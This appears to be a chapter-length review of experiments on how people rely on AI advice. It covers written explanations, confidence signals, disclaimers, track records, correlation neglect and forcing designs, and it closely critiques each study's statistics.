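Cohen and colleagues gave 27 master's students picture puzzles from a collection called RAVEN. Each puzzle shows eight panels of shapes that follow hidden rules, and the solver chooses which of eight further panels completes the pattern. The students answered each puzzle unaided, again after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing its explanation. In one half of the session the AI was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that gave its reasons in a few lines of text. In the other half it was DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles, whose explanation was a heat map of the parts of the pictures that had most affected its answer.

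The students got 37.0% of the puzzles right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after reading its explanation. The answer raised their accuracy but not their confidence, and the explanation mostly made them surer of whatever they had chosen. Some of that extra confidence may have come from seeing the same puzzle a third time, since the explanation always came last.

Unlike in Bansal's experiment, the average does not seem to hide opposite effects when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues analysed 206 cases in which a student's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, the students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. With 27 people, though, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference.

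Students with the lowest confidence in their first answer switched to the AI's in 82% of these cases, and those with the highest in 36%. Cohen and colleagues told everyone that the AI was right about 76% of the time, a rough average of the two models. Claude had solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles, so that figure was too high for half of the session.

### Six right answers and four wrong ones

The other two experiments gave each participant only one kind of support. In one, 100 students worked on puzzles, and in the other, 80 students worked on LSAT questions, with 20 students in each condition. Everyone answered ten hard questions, which Cohen and colleagues picked so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

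On the puzzles, students who saw the AI's answer did much better than students working alone, but adding written reasons, heat maps or probabilities to the answer did not significantly improve their performance further. On the LSAT, students who read reasons written by ChatGPT-5 were the most accurate, ahead of those who read the human-written reasons from Bansal's experiment and those who saw the model's stated probability for each option. They also gave the highest ratings to the support they received.

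Cohen and colleagues report agreement and recovery as percentages, which can be converted to counts because 20 people each answered ten questions.

| With reasons written by a language model | Picture puzzles | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct advice | 101 of 120 (84.2%) | 107 of 120 (89.2%) |
| Error recovery | 13 of 80 (16.2%) | 38 of 80 (47.5%) |
| Joint accuracy | 57.0% | 72.5% |
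| AI alone | 60% | 60% |

Agreement was similar on the two tasks, so about four fifths of the gap in accuracy comes from recovery. On the puzzles, the students rejected 19 of the AI's correct answers and recovered from 13 of its wrong ones, which left them slightly less accurate than the AI. On the LSAT, they rejected 13 correct answers and recovered from 38 wrong ones.

Part of the gap in recovery comes from the number of answer options rather than the explanations, since each puzzle had eight options and these LSAT questions had four. Someone who always knew when the AI was wrong, but guessed among the remaining options, would recover from 14% of the errors on the puzzles and 33% on the LSAT. The puzzle students recovered from barely more than 14%. They may have doubted the AI quite often and still not found the right panel, especially as Cohen and colleagues had deliberately included puzzles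 that most people in the earlier study got wrong.

The LSAT result is also less informative about teamwork than it appears. Students given written reasons beat the AI by 12.5 points, but Cohen and colleagues had no group answering the LSAT questions alone, so we don't know how the students would have scored without help. Their advantage also depends on the AI being weak. If people kept accepting 89.2% of the AI's right answers and correcting 47.5% of its wrong ones, they would beat it only if it was right less than about 81% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 87%.

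The comparisons are uncertain because each condition had only 20 people. On the puzzles, recovery was highest among students who saw probabilities, but the differences between conditions were not significant (p = .055), so it is unclear whether written reasons made recovery worse there. Cohen and colleagues also chose the ten puzzles separately for each condition, so some groups may have had harder ones. On the LSAT, the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and recovery, and one of the two appears to be an error.

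A more serious problem for comparing the tasks is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the puzzle reasons and ChatGPT-5 wrote the LSAT reasons. Claude sometimes miscounted the shapes, so the researchers had to tell it how many there were. The models also had different instructions. Claude explained only the option it had chosen, while ChatGPT-5 wrote a sentence or two about each of the four options and how it related to the question. Cohen and colleagues accept that their experiments can't separate these causes.

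### Did the reasons make checking easier?

On one account, an explanation reduces over-reliance when using it to check the answer takes less effort than doing the task. At first, this seems to fit Cohen and colleagues' results well. Readers can compare a sentence about an LSAT option with the passage it describes, since both are in words. But they have to turn a sentence about how shapes rotate and multiply across a grid back into pictures before they can use it, and by then they have done most of the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar.

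Two of their other results are harder to reconcile with this account. The heat maps did not help either, even though they needed no translation from words to pictures. That is still consistent with the account, because a heat map, like highlighted words in a review, does not make the answer easier to check. But students did worse with the human-written LSAT reasons than with ChatGPT-5's, even though the human-written ones were also short and in words. Effort alone doesn't obviously explain that difference. A more likely explanation is that ChatGPT-5's text covered the options the AI had rejected, which helped readers who doubted the AI's answer consider the alternatives.

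In a harder test, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough science to follow an argument but rarely enough to solve the problem, so they mostly could not check the answers themselves. Each saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they correctly judged right or wrong. There were 25 people in each condition.

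| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

An argument for the AI's answer made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, although they could not check the argument. This suggests that people do not use explanations only to check answers. Showing arguments both for and against an answer protected people best against accepting wrong answers, and they still accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation.

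People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw none, and practically the same share of wrong ones. Their overall accuracy equalled that of people who saw both sides (60.4%). These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that the model's own reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

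The participants also rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument did best, with 83% of ratings favourable, and the model's actual reasoning did worst, with 56.5%. But a different model had written the one-sided argument afterwards, and it contained no information about how DeepSeek R1 had worked, so people were rating how satisfying the text was to read.

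Two-sided reasons had not improved decisions in Bansal's experiment, where people who doubted an answer still had to find the right one. Palod's participants only had to say whether an answer was right, so anyone who doubted a wrong answer could respond correctly without finding the right one.

### Making the reasons more persuasive

If reasons persuade people as well as informing them, more persuasive reasons should do more damage. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) set out to test this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They used tasks similar to those in Marusich's earlier experiment with Alufaisan, in which short rules brought no clear benefit. The 320 participants read tables of facts about people and predicted either whether a person had a high income or whether a student would pass a course.

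All participants saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the instructions. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to make people less tempted to skip it. After each of the 20 cases, participants learned whether they had been right.

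Marusich and colleagues preregistered the prediction that as explanations became more persuasive, accuracy would fall and people would follow the AI more. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four groups (p = .44). Reliance did, but not in the order they expected. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. With mildly persuasive explanations the increase fell just short of significance, and with extremely persuasive ones it was smaller still. The extreme versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which readers may have found off-putting. A ban on such language would not have covered the neutral explanations, which increased reliance most.

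When an AI is right about 70% of the time, people who follow it more often should normally become more accurate. To find out why they had not, Marusich and colleagues analysed right and wrong predictions separately. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence. People who saw only the predictions were fairly good at following right ones more often than wrong ones. With explanations, people were worse at this, because their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones.

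Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, there are two possible answers, and an explanation makes people accept 5% more of its right predictions and 5% more of its wrong ones. In every 100 decisions, people gain 3.5 correct ones and lose 1.5, so accuracy rises by two percentage points. An experiment with 40 people in each combination of task and explanation would probably not detect that. For the gain to vanish, acceptance of wrong predictions would have to rise more than twice as much as acceptance of right ones. The lack of a measured change in accuracy could therefore mean that explanations weakened people's judgement considerably, or that they brought a benefit too small for the experiment to detect.

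Other results also suggested that persuasion did not help. People took much longer to decide after reading the extreme versions. About 30% of those who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation did better than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who read either kind of persuasive explanation, though this difference was not significant.

The tasks were also ones in which no explanation could have shown whether the prediction was right. GPT-4o's text could mention that a student had never failed a class and wanted to go to university, but these facts were already in the table, and plenty of students like that fail. Unlike the end of a maze, a student's result can't be checked from the information given, and the same is true of a lot of real forecasting.

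People doing real work have responded similarly. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a field experiment in which evaluators screened entries to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve. A language model's recommendations improved the evaluators' decisions when given without reasons. When the same recommendations came with a written explanation, the evaluators followed them more and challenged the wrong ones less, and their decisions did not improve.

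### The right conclusion for the wrong reasons

All these experiments treat the explanation as support for a conclusion. But people can also agree with a conclusion and dislike the reasons for it, or share the reasons and dislike the conclusion they lead to. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with the conclusion from agreement with the reasons, using everyday dilemmas that have no correct answer.

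The 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight dilemmas that each set two values against each other. In one, they could go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma, and the researchers matched the replies to the participant's questionnaire. For a participant who cared more about people close to them than about achievement, one adviser recommended the party because being there shows care for the friend. Another recommended it because turning up is good for one's reputation. The third recommended staying at home because looking after a friendship means not overstretching oneself.

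Participants were asked which adviser they would want to consult on a similar decision. They chose the one that shared their reasons but reached the opposite conclusion 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their conclusion 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their conclusion 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear an alternative argued from values they hold.

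That may be so, but the set of choices makes it hard to tell. Two of the three advisers recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, and together they received 60% of the choices. These two differed only in their reasons, and the split between them was 31% to 29%, which is no detectable difference. Participants who wanted to hear the case for the other option could pick only the third adviser, which always argued from the participant's own values. No adviser argued for that option from the other value, so there is no way to know how much the shared reasons contributed. The "matching" conclusion was also inferred from the questionnaire, and someone who values friendship may still have wanted to stay in and prepare.

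Participants then considered the same advisers for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisers would recommend. The adviser with the opposite conclusion lost its lead, and no other adviser took the lead. This time participants could also refuse all three advisers. They refused in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them.

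Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so they can be compared fairly, but drafting involved different situations. All of the choices were hypothetical. Even so, they show a gap between how much people liked an AI's advice and how willing they were to hand it work, which a questionnaire about the advice alone would have missed. Because there were no correct answers, Park's experiment cannot show whether anyone made better decisions.

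### Reasons for false conclusions

In most of the experiments on reasons, the AI argued for wrong answers because it had made a mistake. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied explanations that support a false verdict by design. In their experiment, 589 participants rated how true a news headline was on a scale from 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also read reasons written by GPT-3, an early language model. The researchers had kept only coherent and relevant reasons.

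A false verdict misled people even without reasons. Adding reasons raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and the difference may arise partly because people who already believe a true headline have little room to raise their rating when an honest explanation confirms it.

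People who said they trusted the AI more were more easily misled by a false verdict given without reasons, but adding reasons did not have a detectably larger effect on them. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no less easily misled, and were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline after reading a false explanation for it. A higher score on a test of reflective thinking offered no detectable protection either.

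People believed false headlines less when the reasons given for them did not logically support them. A reader can notice an invalid argument without knowing anything about the topic, but has to look elsewhere to check whether a valid argument's premises are true. When the AI called a true headline false, Danry and colleagues found no significant difference between valid and invalid reasons.

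## How people respond when an AI signals confidence or doubt

People who can't judge an AI's reasons can still decide how much to rely on its answer if they have some sign of how likely it is to be right. The most direct sign is a number, such as "87% confident". A hedge, such as "I'm somewhat sure", expresses confidence in words. Highlighting marks the phrases with the lowest model confidence, and a link to a source lets people check the answer. Many chatbots always display a disclaimer that they can make mistakes. A track record shows how often the AI has been right before, overall or on similar cases.

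A standing disclaimer or an overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can make people more or less cautious but can't show which answers are wrong. In Guo and colleagues' terms, it can directly reduce only the loss from relying on the AI too often or too seldom. A signal that changes with the case can also help people tell good advice from bad, provided it shows more doubt about wrong answers than right ones and people respond to it. The probabilities in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment were such a signal, but they brought no clear benefit.

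### The confidence that readers never see

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and its chosen option tends to have a higher probability when the answer is right. Users normally see only the text, not these probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of this information the text conveys. They asked 122 people to read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each answer was right.

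Researchers can measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by picking one of each at random and checking which has the higher confidence. With random guessing, the right answer would have the higher confidence 50% of the time. It did 75% to 78% of the time using the models' own probabilities, but only 59% to 60% of the time using the participants' estimates. The models' probabilities therefore contained a fair amount of information about their errors, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to people.

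On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overestimated the AI's accuracy. With GPT-3.5, their confidence in its answers differed from its accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic judged its accuracy no better. The choice of questions probably made the overestimate larger. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM2 50%. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate its accuracy on such a set.

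In a further experiment with 179 people, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their real confidence. Participants' confidence closely followed this wording. They were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident when they saw only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may encourage long explanations, because developers tune models towards replies that people prefer, and people tend to prefer longer ones.

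The researchers then simulated an honest AI by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the AI's real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers were no more accurate. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to improve on the AI. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who rejected the AI's answer were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

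### Disclaimers, highlights and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful with advice from GPT-4o. Their 397 participants each answered two hard five-option LSAT questions, and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas and how many jellybeans were in two glass jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing the AI's advice, and earned a small bonus for a correct answer at either stage. The researchers made the LSAT advice correct half the time.

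One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. Another saw the same text followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". For a third group, the researchers coloured words red if the model had given them a probability below roughly 37%, and pink if it was below roughly 61%. This is an imperfect guide to doubt, since a word can have a low probability when several others would have fitted equally well. The last group saw an argument for the AI's answer that never stated the answer itself. This format forces people to engage with the argument before they can follow the advice, though it doesn't signal doubt.

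The table shows how often people followed the LSAT advice when it differed from their first answer.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| An argument without the answer | 58% | 37% |

All three changes reduced over-reliance, although the result for the disclaimer was borderline (p = .05). People who saw highlights or had to work out the answer also followed correct advice less often. Those drops could be due to chance, but they are about what one would expect if the changes made people warier of the AI's advice in general.

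The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved Bo and colleagues' main measure, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. The ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04), which is surprising because the same disclaimer appeared under both right and wrong advice. Bo and colleagues suggest it added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of relying on the AI. But people who saw it spent hardly any more time on the advice than others, so it is unclear what they did differently. The result is also quite possibly due to chance, since it was the only significant one among twelve comparisons of this ratio and rests on two LSAT questions.

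The ratio can also mislead. Someone who follows 20% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice scores 2.0, while someone who follows 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice scores 1.8. But if half the advice is right, the first person correctly follows or rejects 55% of it, and the second person 70%.

Participants got 36.0% of the LSAT answers right alone and 46.1% with the AI. If they had picked the right answer every time either they or the AI had it, they would have scored 62.1%, so they gained about 10 of the 26 points available. They would have scored 50% by copying the AI every time. None of the three changes made a significant difference to accuracy. One reason may be that Bo and colleagues count rejecting wrong advice as appropriate reliance even if the person's own answer is also wrong, so people can rely on the AI more appropriately without getting more answers right.

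Results were less encouraging on the jar task. Participants' estimates were off by 45.7% on average before the advice and 47.0% after it. Always choosing whichever was closer to the truth, their own estimate or the AI's, would have cut the error to 29.0%. None of the changes improved the ratio. People could move part of the way towards the advice, so the findings depend on how far they had to move to count as relying on it. If any movement counts, people who had to calculate the AI's number themselves relied on helpful advice 67% of the time, compared with 91% for ordinary advice. If only near-complete adoption counts, highlighting was the change that reduced reliance on helpful advice, from 47% to 30%. Highlighting seems to have made people hesitate to adopt a number fully, while having to calculate the number led more of them to ignore it.

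People's confidence didn't reliably indicate whether they had used the advice well. On the LSAT, it rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the AI than after they had correctly followed or rejected it. Participants rated the advice as less helpful with each of the three changes, and those who saw highlights also thought it was less accurate. A disclaimer may lose any effect it has after people have seen it hundreds of times, which an experiment with four questions can't test.

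### A record on similar cases

An AI may be right 90% of the time overall but only 55% of the time on a certain kind of case. If it also reports high confidence on those cases, both its overall accuracy and its confidence figure will make people more likely to follow bad advice. People would see the risk if they were shown its record on similar past cases.

Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance in a controlled study with 272 participants. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions. Showing how it had performed on similar earlier cases did improve them, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. Guo and colleagues had recommended this kind of information. Participants who decided better did not report understanding the system better, so asking them whether the information had helped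 their understanding would not have revealed the benefit. This approach requires a record of past cases with known outcomes and a sensible way of deciding which are similar, and a newly installed system may have neither.

Experienced quiz players appear to have built up such records. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) followed 23 players in nine teams through 24 tournament games. Before each round, every team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16 that different people had built from a range of language models. On some questions, the team first agreed on an answer, then saw each AI's answer, stated confidence and explanation before choosing a final answer.

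When players and AI disagreed in the tournaments, using the AI's stated confidence to decide who was right would have worked little better than chance. For example, one question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players said nitrogen, one AI said carbon with 93% confidence, and the other AI said nitrogen with 87%. The players kept their answer and were right. Confidence figures from different systems were not necessarily comparable, because the builders used their own methods to produce them.

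On other questions, an AI could buzz in and answer for the team without asking, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could prevent this by muting the AI. The AI's recent accuracy best predicted whether a team muted it, and teams muted AIs more on topics where AIs struggled, such as music. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting gained points for eight of the nine teams, although 73% of the mutings came later than they would have with perfect foresight.

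Players and AI together did better than either alone. Teams failed to adopt correct AI answers more often than they were misled by wrong ones (3.9% against 1.7%), though most disclaimers address the second problem. The study was observational, however. It did not vary the confidence figures at random, and teams chose which AIs to work with. Each figure also came with a particular answer and explanation, so the results can't show how much the figure itself influenced the players.

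### Confidence inferred from speed

People also infer confidence when an AI gives no explicit signal. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), 113 people watched another participant and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, the observers rated how confident the participant or robot had seemed, from 0 to 100. Both sets of choices came from the same statistical model of a real person's behaviour, so the robot and the human performed alike.

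Observers thought faster choices were more confident. This inference is reasonable for a person, who usually takes longer when unsure, but less reliable for a chatbot, which may be slow because its servers are busy. Observers also rated the robot as more confident than the person (54 versus 46), although the two behaved identically. The gap persisted when the researchers replaced the robot with a "computer algorithm". It was smaller when the task was to say which of two countries had more people (63 versus 59), and there was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

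Colombatto and Fleming suspected that observers started with a belief about what machines are good at. To test this, they showed 57 people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The two then performed equally well, but observers still rated the previously more accurate one as more confident, by about four points. Their ratings therefore depended at least partly on what they believed about the algorithm's accuracy. The effect is modest, and a good track record is normally a sensible basis for such a belief.

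In another of their experiments, 52 people made choices and then saw advice. According to the paper, they changed their minds more often after an algorithm's advice than after a person's. That result needs confirmation because the paper's figures seem inconsistent. Its averages, converted from log-odds, imply that people changed their answer in 87% of disagreements with the algorithm and 61% of disagreements with the person, but it reports an overall rate of only 30%.

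### When the AI agrees

People can also take an AI's agreement with them as a sign that their answer is reliable. In the quiz tournaments, when one of the two AIs repeated a team's wrong answer, the team missed the chance to correct it 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But siding with a two-to-one majority is often sensible, and whether it was a mistake here depends on how independent the votes were.

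Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and your evidence makes one of them 80% likely (odds of 4 to 1). An AI reaches the same answer at the same odds. If its evidence is entirely separate from yours, you can multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. If it used the same facts as you, its agreement adds nothing and the probability stays at 80%. Treating overlapping evidence as separate is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as mistaking agreement for independent corroboration.

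Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out when this bias would make people less accurate. They express evidence as log-odds, which turns multiplying odds into adding. A person who completely ignores the overlap chooses according to the sign of

own evidence + *β* × AI's evidence

where *β* is the person's trust in the AI and 1 means full weight. Let *λ* be the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. With *β* at 1, a sufficiently weak AI makes the person less accurate than working alone whenever *λ* is above one half. At an overlap of 0.9, this happens if the AI's evidence is less than 80% as strong as the person's. The shared evidence counts twice and can outweigh something that only the person noticed. Trusting the AI less reduces the harm, so in this situation distrust is useful.

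Double-counting does little harm to accuracy, however. With *β* at 1, Kong and colleagues' formula implies that it leaves a person at most about one and a half percentage points less accurate than they would be alone. Repeated evidence usually supports the answer the person would have chosen anyway, so it affects certainty much more than accuracy, as in the example where 80% became 94%. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Amine Bennouna, comparing the effect to an echo chamber in which people become more convinced without any new evidence.

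The model assumes correlation neglect, meaning that people fail to account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's, so it can't show that they are prone to it. Kong and colleagues looked for this neglect in an existing dataset in which people answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or a small Llama model. Help from the AI raised accuracy from 61% to 82%. The data ruled out complete neglect but could not show how much people allowed for the overlap. The estimated overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so there was little shared evidence to count twice. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) provides more direct support. In it, the researcher Alex Moehring reports that people failed to account for the overlap in research with fact-checkers and radiologists.

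Kong and colleagues found that people relied on the AI too little. They estimate that people gave its evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. People still sided with GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements, so the under-reliance was less extreme than this estimate suggests. The researchers measured the AI's evidence by how often it answered each question correctly in up to 50 attempts, but participants saw only its reply. Some of the under-reliance may therefore reflect information that participants didn't have.

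Infobae also attributes a 2.6-point gain in joint performance to adjusting people's trust, but the gain came from a simulation and nobody's trust changed. When a participant and the AI disagreed, Kong and colleagues replaced the participant's choice with that of a rule based on the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements and raised joint accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. With Llama, joint accuracy was 1.4 points lower under the rule than with the participants' own choices. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the participants' ability to read Llama's answers and judge the reasoning themselves.

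## When the advice arrives, and whether the AI tells, asks or converses

In most experiments on AI advice, participants have to answer every question. Outside the laboratory, people can usually say they don't know, then look up the answer or leave the decision to someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how often people still admit they don't know when an AI's answer is available.

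### An answer in place of "I don't know"

Their five experiments had 3,132 participants in total. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*. People typed their answers and could decline any question by leaving it blank or writing that they didn't know. The researchers also counted random typing as declining, but not a hesitant guess such as "green?".

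The researchers picked details that online text about films rarely mentions, so that a language model would tend to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always did. Leading models they tried in July 2026 often got the same questions right, so participants saw much worse advice than a good chatbot would have given them. The researchers did this deliberately, because when advice is usually right, following it is sensible, and nobody could call a drop in "I don't know" answers a mistake.

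In the first experiment, half the participants could send any question to the model. They declined to answer 6% of the questions, while people without AI declined 36%. The model failed to respond to about one request in ten, so for the replication the researchers stored three wrong replies to each question and showed one at random to anyone who asked. In the replication, people with access to AI declined to answer 3% of the questions, compared with 44% for people without it.

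The other three experiments (Studies 2 to 4) added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Under that rule, answering pays on average only if the person is more than 50% likely to be right. Study 4 also removed the choice of whether to see the advice, which appeared automatically next to each question, much as AI summaries do above search results.

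| Study and advice | Money at stake | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3, no AI | no | 27.8% | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| Study 3, AI on request | no | 10.5% | 87.8% | 1.7% |
| Study 3, no AI | yes | 26.9% | 32.4% | 40.7% |
| Study 3, AI on request | yes | 16.0% | 76.2% | 7.8% |
| Study 4, no AI | no | 27.1% | 38.4% | 34.5% |
| Study 4, AI always displayed | no | 7.2% | 91.6% | 1.2% |
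| Study 4, no AI | yes | 27.1% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Study 4, AI always displayed | yes | 14.3% | 78.6% | 7.1% |

Advice on request reduced "I don't know" answers about as much as advice that appeared automatically. This may be because people requested it for 88% of the questions when no money was at stake.

Across Studies 2 to 4, people without money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with the AI. The researchers had assigned them to groups at random, so the lower score with the AI means that many people gave up answers they would have got right alone. That score is close to the 11% or so that someone would have got by copying every reply, since two of the 18 stored replies were acceptable after all under the paper's scoring key (a green turtle and a mostly white football kit).

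Only Study 2 measured confidence. Without AI or money, people's average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 and they got 27.6% of the questions right, so they judged fairly accurately how little they knew. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 and accuracy fell to 10.0%. People without AI can also be overconfident. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a trial of hard questions with two possible answers, in which people without AI were 64.3% confident on average but got 47% right.

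The data did not support Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that money would make people decline questions more often, but less so when they had an AI. In Study 3, money raised the share of declined questions by nine percentage points without AI and by six with it. In Study 2, money made no detectable difference to either group.

Having money at stake made people with AI more accurate. In Study 3 they requested advice less often, and in Study 4, where they could not avoid seeing it, they must have overridden it more often. They may have looked up answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. But people without AI had the same reason to look up answers, and money did not improve their accuracy in these two studies. Even with money at stake, people with AI regained only about a third of the accuracy they had lost because of the advice.

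Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond, but the threshold may not have changed. Under the payment rule, someone who believes the AI and feels 75% sure should answer, and their only mistake is believing the AI. The researchers accept that they cannot yet tell which explanation is right.

Because the advice was deliberately wrong, the experiments cannot show whether access to AI leaves people worse off in ordinary use, where it would turn many "I don't know" answers into correct ones. They also had no group that received equally wrong advice from a person. If a friend had said that the turtle was yellow, many people might have written "yellow" too. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with the older finding that people give an adviser's opinion too little weight, but participants in that research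 usually started with their own opinion, while many people asked about a cartoon turtle have none.

### Making people wait, commit or click

If a ready answer stops people from using what they know, a designer could hold the answer back. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements, and psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) were the first to test several such functions as a remedy for over-reliance on AI.

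Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour but fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested both and explained its choice of replacement. On a quarter of the photographs, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

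In the ordinary designs, the advice appeared immediately. One version also showed a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. The forcing designs held the advice back. One required people to answer before they saw the advice, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The last showed the advice only to people who clicked a button.

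| Finding the ingredient with the most carbohydrates | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance, though people who used them still did much worse on the photographs the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people caught more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its good advice. The AI was right on three quarters of the photographs, so these averages imply that accuracy on the ones it got right fell from about 72% to about 67%.

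Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so their experiment can't show that committing to an answer first works better than just waiting. Researchers have since compared advice before and after a first judgement in a clinical trial with doctors. The button was meant as a light form of forcing, but the film experiments suggest that it may be too light when people badly want an answer, since participants requested advice for nearly every question.

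The researchers describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, but the evidence is mixed. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but did not find the task harder. The forcing designs also got slightly lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system, though these differences could be due to chance. The correlations show the trade-off more clearly. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted it more and liked their design more did worse. This could be because people who trust an AI tend to follow it.

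Buçinca and colleagues also compared how forcing affected participants with high and low "need for cognition", meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of the high group who got both ingredients right from 2% to 11%. In the low group the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. The researchers warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups.

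The benefits were much more equal on the easier half of the task, finding the ingredient to remove. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose from 8% to 29% in one group and from 9% to 26% in the other. The people who enjoyed thinking objected to the forcing designs, and their trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56, while the other group's stayed at 3.93. As the researchers suggest, it may therefore be possible to use stricter designs with people who dislike effort without losing their goodwill.

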